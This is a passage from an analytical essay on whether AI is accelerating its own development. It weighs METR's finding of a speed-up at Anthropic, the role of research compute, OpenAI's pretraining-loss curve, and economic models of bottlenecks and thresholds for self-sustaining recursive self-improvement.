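There are also good reasons to distrust the 12. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's gain is not the same as the company's gain. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in May, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

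It is unclear what a number like this means. Greenblatt raised the problem in April, after Anthropic reported a fourfold gain, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Read strictly, a fourfold gain means that the company would be just as well off with no AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought a gain that large, in this sense, was very unlikely. An engineer who says "12 times" may be thinking of the tasks that AI does well, or of extra work that nobody would have done without it.

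Timing also accounts for some of the gap. The staff described the best model available in October, while the index covers models that Anthropic developed throughout the previous year, mostly with weaker assistants. Under Greenblatt's formula, the earlier self-reported uplift of 6 would make progress about 2.7 times as fast, just inside the confidence interval. If the October reports are accurate, the effect should appear in models that Anthropic trains in 2027.

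All of these conversions treat the index as a measure of software progress, but it is only a rough one. The index also rises when a company uses more training compute, which kept growing at its earlier rate. Suppose half of the earlier rise came from training compute and half from better software. If the compute half continued as before, the software half must have become 2.8 times as fast for the index to rise at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The implied uplift would then be about 6.5 instead of 3.2. But if the index overstates progress because it relies on easily graded tasks, the true software speed-up is smaller. The size of a point on the index also depends on the statistical model that puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale.

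The result still surprised some sceptics. thezvi recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6.

### How much of the credit belongs to chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also speed up its research by running more experiments. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that companies also spend compute on synthetic data and on models they never release.

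Three weeks after METR's assessment, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research compute accounts for a large share of the speed-up. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each chip that runs their experiments becomes more valuable. A sensible company would then move more compute into research.

In Greenblatt's formula, the value of one extra unit of compute rises with uplift^0.55 and falls with research compute^0.55. If the price of compute stays constant, the company should keep adding compute until its research compute has grown by the same factor as uplift, because the two effects then cancel out. An uplift of 2 therefore leads to twice the research compute, and progress doubles, with 55% of the improvement coming from labour and 45% from compute. These percentages are shares of the logarithm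 of the improvement, so the contributions of factors that multiply each other add up to 100%.

METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Tadepalli divides that 80% between AI and research compute in the ratio 55 to 45. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, with the remaining 20% still unexplained.

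Some of METR's interviews support him. One researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" to see which ones work, and another said they were limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. These comments suggest that Anthropic ran many more experiments, though they don't show how many more chips it used.

Tadepalli inferred the growth in research compute from what a rational company would do, and Anthropic's accounts offer a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent at least an estimated $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, which is 4.9 times as much.

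Most of this growth doesn't explain the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute was already growing quickly before 2026. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* traces the company's total compute and infrastructure spending from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If improvements get harder to find, a company needs steadily growing compute just to keep a constant pace, so only growth beyond the old trend can explain a faster one.

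Total compute spending rose by a factor of 3.8 between the two half-years, close to the usual trend. If spending on training, research and internal use had risen only in proportion, it would have reached about $4.6 billion. The actual figure was 29% higher. Greenblatt's formula then gives an answer about halfway between METR's and Tadepalli's:

| Research compute beyond the old trend | Implied uplift | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share | Pace without the extra compute |
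|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 80% | 0% | 1.9 |
| 29% more | 2.1 | 62% | 18% | 1.7 |
| 67% more, as Tadepalli's argument implies | 1.7 | 44% | 36% | 1.5 |

The middle row is a rough estimate. The figures stop in June 2026, about four months before METR finished its assessment, and dollars are an imperfect measure of computing power. The spending also includes final training runs and the use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff, and the formula would count much of that use as labour.

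The assumption that compute always costs the same is probably the weakest part of Tadepalli's argument, as he acknowledges. To give its researchers more compute, Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training or from paying customers. It told investors that customers want more compute than it can supply, and its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Moving a chip from customers to researchers therefore probably costs Anthropic much more in lost sales than it used to, which would discourage it from moving as many.

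Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute. That 80% is a share of the acceleration that AI and compute explain together. If 20% of the total acceleration is unexplained, AI's share of the total would be about 64%. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share of the explained part stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples with each doubling.

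A company may also need time to adjust. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so it could not have bought chips in 2025 for an uplift it did not expect. But it runs its compute as a single pool and can reassign what it already has. The share of compute that served customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27% between the two half-years, which fits Tadepalli's account. He would be "shocked" if leading labs did not think about this allocation every month. AI would get 80% of the joint credit only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment.

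The weight on labour could also be wrong, but a different weight would not necessarily favour METR. If companies spend money on each input in proportion to its contribution, the weight on compute should be higher than 0.45, because they spend more on research compute than on staff. If that weight is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the same argument implies that AI accounts for only about 27% of the acceleration.

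METR and Tadepalli could both be right, in a sense, because they assign credit differently. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made them worth running, AI caused the whole chain of events. The lower share measures only how much faster AI would have made progress if research compute had stayed on its old path. In the bottom row of the table, the pace would have been about 1.5 times the old one instead of 1.9. That comparison is the relevant one for a capacity limit, which is why Tadepalli thinks his result favours regulating research compute.

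### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The OpenAI data cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

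OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November, reports models' losses on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A 2026 model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, a probability of about 50%.

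On OpenAI's plot, the loss falls much more steeply in 2026 than in the years before. Standard scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as training compute grows, would have predicted a slowdown. A typical one is

loss = E + A / C^α

where C is training compute, E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and A and α are constants. Suppose that E is 0.5 and α is 0.1. Starting from a loss of 0.91, three successive tenfold increases in compute would lower the loss by about 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05. With steady growth in compute, the curve should therefore flatten.

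With the same invented numbers, a fairly small drop can represent a lot of progress. Going from 0.99 to 0.91 takes about 6 times the compute, and going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 95 times. Better algorithms can supply part of that increase, since they reach the same loss with less compute. As Pachocki acknowledges, nobody knows the true floor, so this conversion can't be precise.

Earlier progress on this measure was so slow that the steep fall does not mean OpenAI's research as a whole accelerated as sharply. The data points listed in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but mostly through later training stages and reasoning, which this measure does not capture. Anthropic's index includes such gains, so the two companies'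 speed-ups are not directly comparable.

Some of the apparent acceleration could also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new method uses 10% fewer tokens for the same code, each token contains more information, and an equally good model's loss per token would be about 11% higher. Without a correction, this would hide real progress before 2026 and make the later drop look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI had only a little test text.

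Even if the acceleration is entirely real, it is weak evidence of a self-improvement loop. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks a flood of new pretraining ideas from AI is conceivable as soon as 2027, but most of the 2026 curve came before anything like that.

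Pachocki suggests that companies agree on limits to development based partly on this measure, but also lists its weaknesses. Developers test their models on different text and train them on different mixtures of data, so losses are hard to compare between companies. A given loss also does not correspond to any particular task, and it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at a loss of 0.76.

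OpenAI's record of its own models avoids the difficulty of comparing companies, but it still omits later training. Someone who had followed only this curve from 2023 to 2025 would have thought that OpenAI had stopped making progress.

### Whether the curves show a limit

Neither company's data appear to show a loop that has levelled off, but a speed-up doesn't rule out a capacity limit. In the worked example at the start, the weekly gain rose from 7.8% to 10.5% and stayed there once reviewers were fully occupied. Comparing the average pace before and after the change would show an acceleration of about a third, but wouldn't show that the pace had stopped rising.

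METR's 1.9 is a comparison of the same kind, with one slope before October 2025 and another after. It shows that the pace rose, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the pace is still rising. The successive estimates of at least 1.5, then 1.7, then 1.9 suggest that it is, since each included newer models, but the uncertainty in the last estimate is large enough to cover all three.

The idea that there is no limit has the least support. It relies on an elasticity of substitution of 1 or more, which the index cannot confirm, and on METR's low-confidence finding about the next 12 months. The limits may also have changed along with Anthropic's research process. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, by Anthropic's count, and an automatic reviewer now checks every change. Human review could have been a serious limit early in the year and a smaller one by October.

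The data fit well with a limit that is still some distance away. At σ = 0.71 with equal weights, the ceiling is 5.7 times the old pace, and a company at 1.9 would have plenty of room left. With more weight on compute, the ceiling is 2.8, and Anthropic would already be two-thirds of the way there. Near the ceiling, its staff would report ever larger productivity gains while the index stopped accelerating. The jump in self-reports from about 6 to 12 may be a small step in that direction, or may just reflect enthusiasm for a new model.

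There is more direct evidence that Anthropic is overcoming a compute limit by buying more compute. Its compute spending has roughly quadrupled every year, a growing share has gone to uses other than serving customers, and at least one researcher named compute as one of two remaining constraints. Tadepalli likewise thinks METR's finding of no bottleneck in experiment compute is true because Anthropic can keep adding more. Compute efficiency has also improved, and a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, commenting in a personal capacity, thinks these gains are a very large part of the acceleration.

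Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of slower growth in the supply of chips. If research compute only doubled over the next year instead of quadrupling, it would end the year at half the level of the old trend, and the pace of progress would be about 27% lower, at 1.4 instead of 1.9. To make up for the missing chips, the uplift from AI would have to rise by another 76%, which is a large increase but smaller than the one Anthropic's staff reported within a few months.

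Anthropic has signed contracts for additional computing capacity to avoid that situation. Tom's Hardware estimates that these commitments total roughly $800 billion. The five largest deals alone would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

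## Waiting time and work that cannot be divided

Buying more chips doesn't let a step start before the step it depends on has finished. A model learns through a long chain of small updates to its parameters, and each update starts from the values that the previous one produced. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 updates of one minute each, which takes about 69 days. With more chips, a laboratory can divide the work within each update and perhaps finish it in ten seconds, which shortens the run to about 12 days, but it still has to do the updates one after another.

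Experiments form chains too, because the result of one often determines what to try next. If each of ten experiments takes three days and depends on the one before, the series takes a month. A laboratory with spare chips could save time by running possible follow-ups before it has the earlier results. If every experiment has two possible outcomes, each leading to a different follow-up, the laboratory could run all 1,023 possible experiments at once and finish in three days, although it would need only ten of the results. With ten possible follow-ups at each step, it would have to run about 1.1 billion experiments.

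*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses the example of raising productivity at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to develop the simulator first.

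Experiments that must run one after another take time even if AI does all the work. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit, though the slow part in the earlier example was work that only a person could do. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper about when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, makes the same point about spending, which speeds up research most when researchers can try several approaches in parallel and get results quickly.

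### How fast an improvement can compound

Burtsev calculates how delay affects the whole loop. If researchers find one extra improvement, it makes the next AI better at research, which leads to further improvements, but only after a delay T, the time the original improvement takes to reach a working successor. R is the size of the effect that returns after one round, as a multiple of the original effect, after allowing for losses in the pipeline and the growing difficulty of further progress. Over successive rounds, the effect grows if R is above 1 and dies away if R is below 1.

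After one delay the effect is R times its original size, after two it is R², and after a time t it is R^(t/T). This is exponential growth, and its rate cannot exceed

ln(R) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. If R is 1.5 and T is four months, the maximum rate is 0.405/4, or about 10% a month, and the effect takes at least 6.8 months to double.

More research brings the loop closer to this limit but cannot take it past the limit. Suppose that, at the current pace, direct research becomes about 10% less productive each month as the easy ideas run out. In Burtsev's equations, with the same R and T, the effect then doubles every 22 months. Ten times as much research throughput shortens this to about 8.5 months, and a hundred times as much shortens it only to 7.0. At that point the laboratory would gain far more from a shorter delay. Cutting T to two months would lower the minimum doubling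 time to 3.4 months. Raising R to 2.25 instead would have the same effect.

This limit comes from a model, and the values of 1.5 and four months are only illustrations. Nobody has measured R at an AI company. Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year in his main scenarios. With R at 1.5, that would give a minimum doubling time of about ten months. The limit applies only to the effect of the feedback, so an AI company can improve its models faster in other ways, such as by buying more chips.

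R may not stay constant either. Burtsev expects it to fall as researchers use up the ideas within one approach to AI, and a breakthrough could raise it again. If R kept rising, so would the limit on growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how fast growth could then become. He calls the time one round of the loop takes its generation time. If generation time has a minimum, growth can accelerate enormously but can't reach a singularity, a finite date at which the AI's level mathematically becomes infinite. This is because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

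A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Halving it each time, as in Chalmers's scenario, is sufficient. Suppose instead that the first generation takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3, with the nth taking 12/n months. About 80 generations then fit into five years and about 12,000 into ten, but the number is finite over any fixed period.

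Some loops are already very short: an AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds it. Better pretraining takes months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. Ord thinks the shortest loops would soon stop producing gains if the rest of the process stayed the same. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while generation times fell, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once those times stopped falling.

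That steady rate could still be very high. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, which he considers dangerous even if the pace never increased again. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

### Shortening the training run

Training a leading model from scratch takes months, so it could account for much of the delay. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes two ways around this, one of which is to keep improving an existing model after training. This could be done by directly changing parts of the model, or through fine-tuning and the other methods that would also save research compute. It is unclear how long this would work without a new base model.

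The other way is to use some of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. Eth and Davidson argue that repeated gains could keep shortening the runs, so retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They accept that the company may not be able to shorten every run and still make progress fast enough. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, which would rule out a singularity but not a very large speed-up before then.

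Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining delays acceleration. It assumes that AI does all the research on fixed hardware, and that software must double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining included, training time must also halve, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling of software would be enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two, so retraining slows the fastest scenarios the most.

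The 20% figure is for a case where companies have already shortened their training runs as progress sped up. In a second calculation, AI takes over all research suddenly, while runs are still long. The table shows how many months then pass in the model before software becomes infinitely good, which represents a completed explosion.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Runs of 30 days at the start | Runs of 100 days at the start |
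|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles the time if runs start at 30 days and more than triples it if they start at 100 days. Even the longest delay in the table is less than two years. Improvements made after training could reduce the delay, but the model leaves them out. It also reserves half of the compute for retraining, so part of the slowdown may come from having fewer chips for research rather than from waiting.

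The delay could be longer if training is hard to spread across more chips. Forethought assumes that a company can use a twofold efficiency gain to halve the length of a training run. The run may not shorten that much if each update needs less compute but the number of updates stays the same, because very small updates are hard to divide among many chips.

### How many researchers can work at once

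If a company doubles everything in a factory, it can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. Doubling everything used in research doesn't guarantee twice the output, as Trammell points out, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Standard economic models of research allow for some duplication, but they assume that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit.

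Trammell instead models the effective amount of research as the smaller of two quantities: the research inputs available, and the amount that current methods can divide, coordinate and recombine. He calls these methods parallelization technology. Suppose a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 of them usefully busy. It will progress no faster than a laboratory with 10,000 until it finds better ways to organise them.

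The outcome depends on how quickly that ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, it does not affect an explosion. If it rises more slowly than those inputs but faster than technology as a whole advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

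Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to coordinate them, though he gives no data for this. If he is right, past growth is weak evidence about the ceiling, because research rarely reached it. Forecasters who infer an explosion from how strongly AI software has responded to additional research are then extrapolating to numbers of researchers at which the response may be quite different. History could still count against an explosion, because if algorithms improved more slowly than research inputs grew, a loop with fixed inputs would not explode in Trammell's model either.

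AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything existing ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but perhaps only once. His example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's agent teams, in which several agents work on one project. A simpler example is giving each agent its own direction to explore, as people did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

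Coordination can matter more than the number of agents. Suppose there are 100 ideas worth trying, and 100 agents each choose one without consulting the others. If they choose completely at random, they will try about 63 different ideas. If they are similar models that choose one of the ten most obvious ideas 90% of the time, they will try only about 19. Using 1,000 such agents would raise this to about 70, whereas the original 100 could cover every idea if each were assigned a different one.

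Trammell does not estimate how long the ceiling would delay an explosion, and he says it may not cause any delay. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. That would be a useful test of coordination, but speedrun trials are so short that we would learn little from the result about research in which each experiment takes weeks.

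### Losses from adding more agents

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects severe losses from parallel work. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he argued that AI will become central to its own development, but that more agents and compute will bring more repetition and waste. He thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert argues that a researcher who directs three or four agents gains a lot, but that few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Like Salvaggio, he expects similar models to propose similar solutions. He concludes that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed to run experiments. He doubts that agents that are good at improving a single score can replace that intuition, because the best researchers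 make many ideas work together in one model.

The best reply is that people may not have to assign the tasks for much longer. If AI systems become better than the top researchers at choosing what to try, they can direct the other agents, and the limit of 30 or 40 agents per person will no longer matter. Lambert expects models to also struggle to find enough good tasks, but their limit could be much higher. Duplication may also be fixable. Trammell agrees that it severely limits AI today, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, since a neural network is much easier to change than a brain.

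There is some evidence that the necessary judgement is improving. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements of research taste into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress and can produce an explosion from better taste alone. In their data, taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points under one existing set of assumptions. Using their rate raised the share of simulations with such an explosion from 51% to 88%. The result depends on assumptions about parts of research taste that they did not measure, and their tasks were much narrower than the work Lambert describes.

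The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic does not settle the disagreement, because Lambert had predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step. He expects the losses to show when companies try to use thousands of agents on problems that need a new approach. The reply is also stronger against his point about intuition than against his point about experiment time, because better judgement can reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs, but the remaining experiments still take time to run.

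## An economic model of the whole loop

Review, chips and waiting time each limit one part of the loop. Finding out whether the whole loop can keep accelerating requires a single model of all the parts. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, including Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, built one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

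### The condition for acceleration

The model describes each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If having 1% more chips leads to 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

The loop begins with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips. The better model helps researchers discover improvements faster, and those improvements raise efficiency again. Past progress also affects discovery directly, whether or not AI does any research. It can make the next improvement easier to find by providing better tools, or harder by using up the easy ideas. Acceleration sustains itself if

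direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

All three effects are elasticities, and discovery means the amount of efficiency researchers add per month. The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If algorithms become twice as efficient and researchers add twice as much efficiency each month, the percentage gain stays the same. Growth speeds up only if they add more than twice as much.

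Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability raises discovery by 0.35%. The total is then 0.4 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 7%, so the loop accelerates even if staff and chips stay fixed. Without AI's contribution, the total would be 0.4, and growth would slow unless the laboratory kept adding researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have been in that position, with direct effects well below 1.

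### How a shortage weakens the loop

Elasticities can change as the loop runs. For example, capability has less effect on discovery if better AI supplies more and more of one input while another stays scarce. Because the model multiplies the links together, one weak link reduces AI's whole contribution.

The production function for research labour and compute shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that better AI adds to research labour, that labour and compute start with equal weights, and that research compute is fixed. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, 1% more labour at first raises discovery by 0.5%. After labour has grown tenfold, another 1% raises discovery by only 0.29%, and after it has grown a hundredfold, by 0.14%. In the example above, a tenfold increase in labour would reduce the effect of capability on discovery from 0.35 to 0.2 and the total from 1.1 to 0.8. The loop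 would accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating, even though the AI kept improving. If the elasticity were 1, the effect would stay at 0.35 and the acceleration would continue.

A shortage of staff works the same way if AI can do only some research tasks. So does a shortage of inference compute, the chips that run the AI researchers, because even a very capable model contributes little if the laboratory can run only a few copies. In the pipeline example at the start, AI's contribution falls to zero once the reviewers are fully occupied. If every adopted change still adds 0.5%, the direct effect is exactly 1, so the weekly gain stays at 10.5%.

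Training compute can become scarce too. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. If the supply of chips were fixed, capability would eventually stop rising, however many improvements the AI researchers found. The evidence that many past advances help mainly large models could be read this way. But researchers may have found so many advances of that kind because they expected to have more compute every year. A laboratory whose chip supply stopped growing would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, and we can't tell from past data how many of those exist.

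### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model requires two processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Both start at 1, so A is 0.5. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, A rises to about 0.91, or 1.8 times its starting value. Even if the second process became infinitely efficient, A could only reach 1, twice its starting value. This is Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up.

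At first, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, another 1% improvement raises it by only 0.09%. A loop that depends on this process can therefore satisfy the condition at the start and fail it later, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. To start another, AI would have to begin improving the first process.

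There can also be a limit on how much a process can improve. If code uses 50% of the chips' theoretical speed, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where verifying results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Rapid improvements in work that is easy to verify would be weak evidence that work on new designs is about to speed up.

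AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving much at most other things. The loop requires only skill at optimising algorithms, so it could accelerate inside a laboratory while progress on messier tasks, and the economic effects that depend on them, continued at roughly the old pace.

### The 15% threshold

To estimate how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

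return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Research effort combines staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The efficiency estimate comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, and the effort estimate comes from data on staff numbers and chip supplies.

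Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A tenfold increase in training compute has raised a model's score by about 15 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold increase in algorithmic efficiency does the same. This makes the third factor 6.5 in the formula's units. The condition then holds if each additional point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a company would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

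To make its algorithms three times as efficient in a year, a company has needed three times the previous year's research effort, which it got by hiring people and buying chips. That gain is worth about seven index points. If those seven points made AI useful enough to triple research effort on their own, the company could keep up the pace without hiring more people or buying more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect of a point from the fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026. They assume that the gain was roughly zero in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. With this estimate, the formula gives a total of 0.56, below the 1 required for self-sustaining acceleration.

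The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey overstated the gain. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, even a true fourfold gain would raise research effort by only about 5% per point. Using Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 instead of the survey's lowers this to about 3%, and the total to 0.2.

The threshold is uncertain as well, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a lot. If research effort triples each year, the threshold changes as follows:

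| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, even 9% per point would be enough. The growth of research effort may have changed too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

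An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average gain would be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of a point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

METR's findings on Anthropic came out seven weeks after this calibration. The 12-fold gain that staff reported in October was three times the figure from April. Anthropic's version of the index was rising by about 26 points a year, so it would have gained roughly 13 points over those six months. A threefold gain over 13 points is again about 9% per point. The self-reports show a large increase in productivity but no increase in the effect of each point. However, informal polls are too unreliable to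 settle this, and the two versions of the index may use slightly different units.

METR's main finding, that progress had become about twice as fast, is also compatible with a loop below the threshold. If outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, a loop with a total of S eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by at least 1/(1 − S). A total of 0.5 is enough to double it, and 0.56 gives a factor of 2.3. But growth would then slow if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

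### When revenue buys more chips

The analysis so far has treated the supply of chips as set outside the loop. But a company with better models can earn more money, which it can spend on chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add these effects of revenue to the condition, so a loop that stays below 1 on software alone can exceed 1 when revenue is included.

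Revenue at leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's version of the index rose by 13.6 points a year before its recent speed-up. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, each point was worth about 8% more revenue. By this rough estimate, a company that got ten times as much training compute, which adds 15 points to the index, would earn 3.4 times as much revenue and could buy 3.4 times as many chips. If it could buy ten times as many, this route would be self-sustaining without any algorithmic progress. A 3.4-fold increase contributes about 0.53 to the total.

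Adding this to the 0.56 from the generous software estimate already gives more than 1. The more cautious estimate of 0.2 gives a total of about 0.73, which rises to just under 1 when the experiments that extra revenue pays for are included. These sums are probably too high, because revenue also grows when more people learn to use existing models. They still suggest that a company limited by compute can be much closer to sustained acceleration than its software loop alone implies.

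This way around the limit is slower than better software, since a company has to sell its models, order chips and wait for data centres. It also works better for one company than for all of them. A single company can outbid its rivals without changing the price of chips much, but the whole industry cannot buy more chips than factories make. The global supply has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but power supply and local opposition could slow that growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance. Investors fund much of the industry's spending, so companies can buy chips before the revenue arrives, but they may have to stop if investors lose confidence.

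### When review limits the feedback

Burtsev reaches a similar threshold from a different starting point. His reproduction number, the R from the calculation of delays, is

R = χa/σ

Here, *a* is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing limited the effect; χ, operational closure, is the share of that effect that gets through the pipeline; and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. This σ is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution. Improvements amplify themselves if R is above 1.

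Overloaded reviewers lower χ, the share of the potential gain that the pipeline passes on. With a at 3 and σ at 2, R is 1.2 when χ is 80%, but falls to 0.75 if a growing queue cuts χ to 50%. In Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers and chips speeds up a laboratory's progress but leaves R unchanged, unless the additions also clear the queue.

Burtsev's scenarios assume that the pipeline improves as AI does, with χ rising from one half towards 1. They place today's AI at 0 and the limit of the current approach at 1. Depending on a, the time between illustrative milestones for general and superhuman AI ranges from 53 years to less than six months, compared with 72 years without feedback. He chose these values to show different kinds of behaviour and did not estimate them from data.

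If human review kept χ at one half, R would start at 0.75 in the scenario with a = 3 and fall from there, so the loop would never amplify itself. With a = 6, amplification would end a third of the way to the limit instead of two-thirds. Much of the speed in the middle scenarios therefore comes from the assumption that more capable AI also gets its work through the pipeline more easily.

Burtsev also shows that measuring only one laboratory can underestimate the loop. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 and pass improvements to each other with a strength of 0.4. Together they have an R of 1.1, although neither could sustain the process alone.

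### Why other forecasts differ

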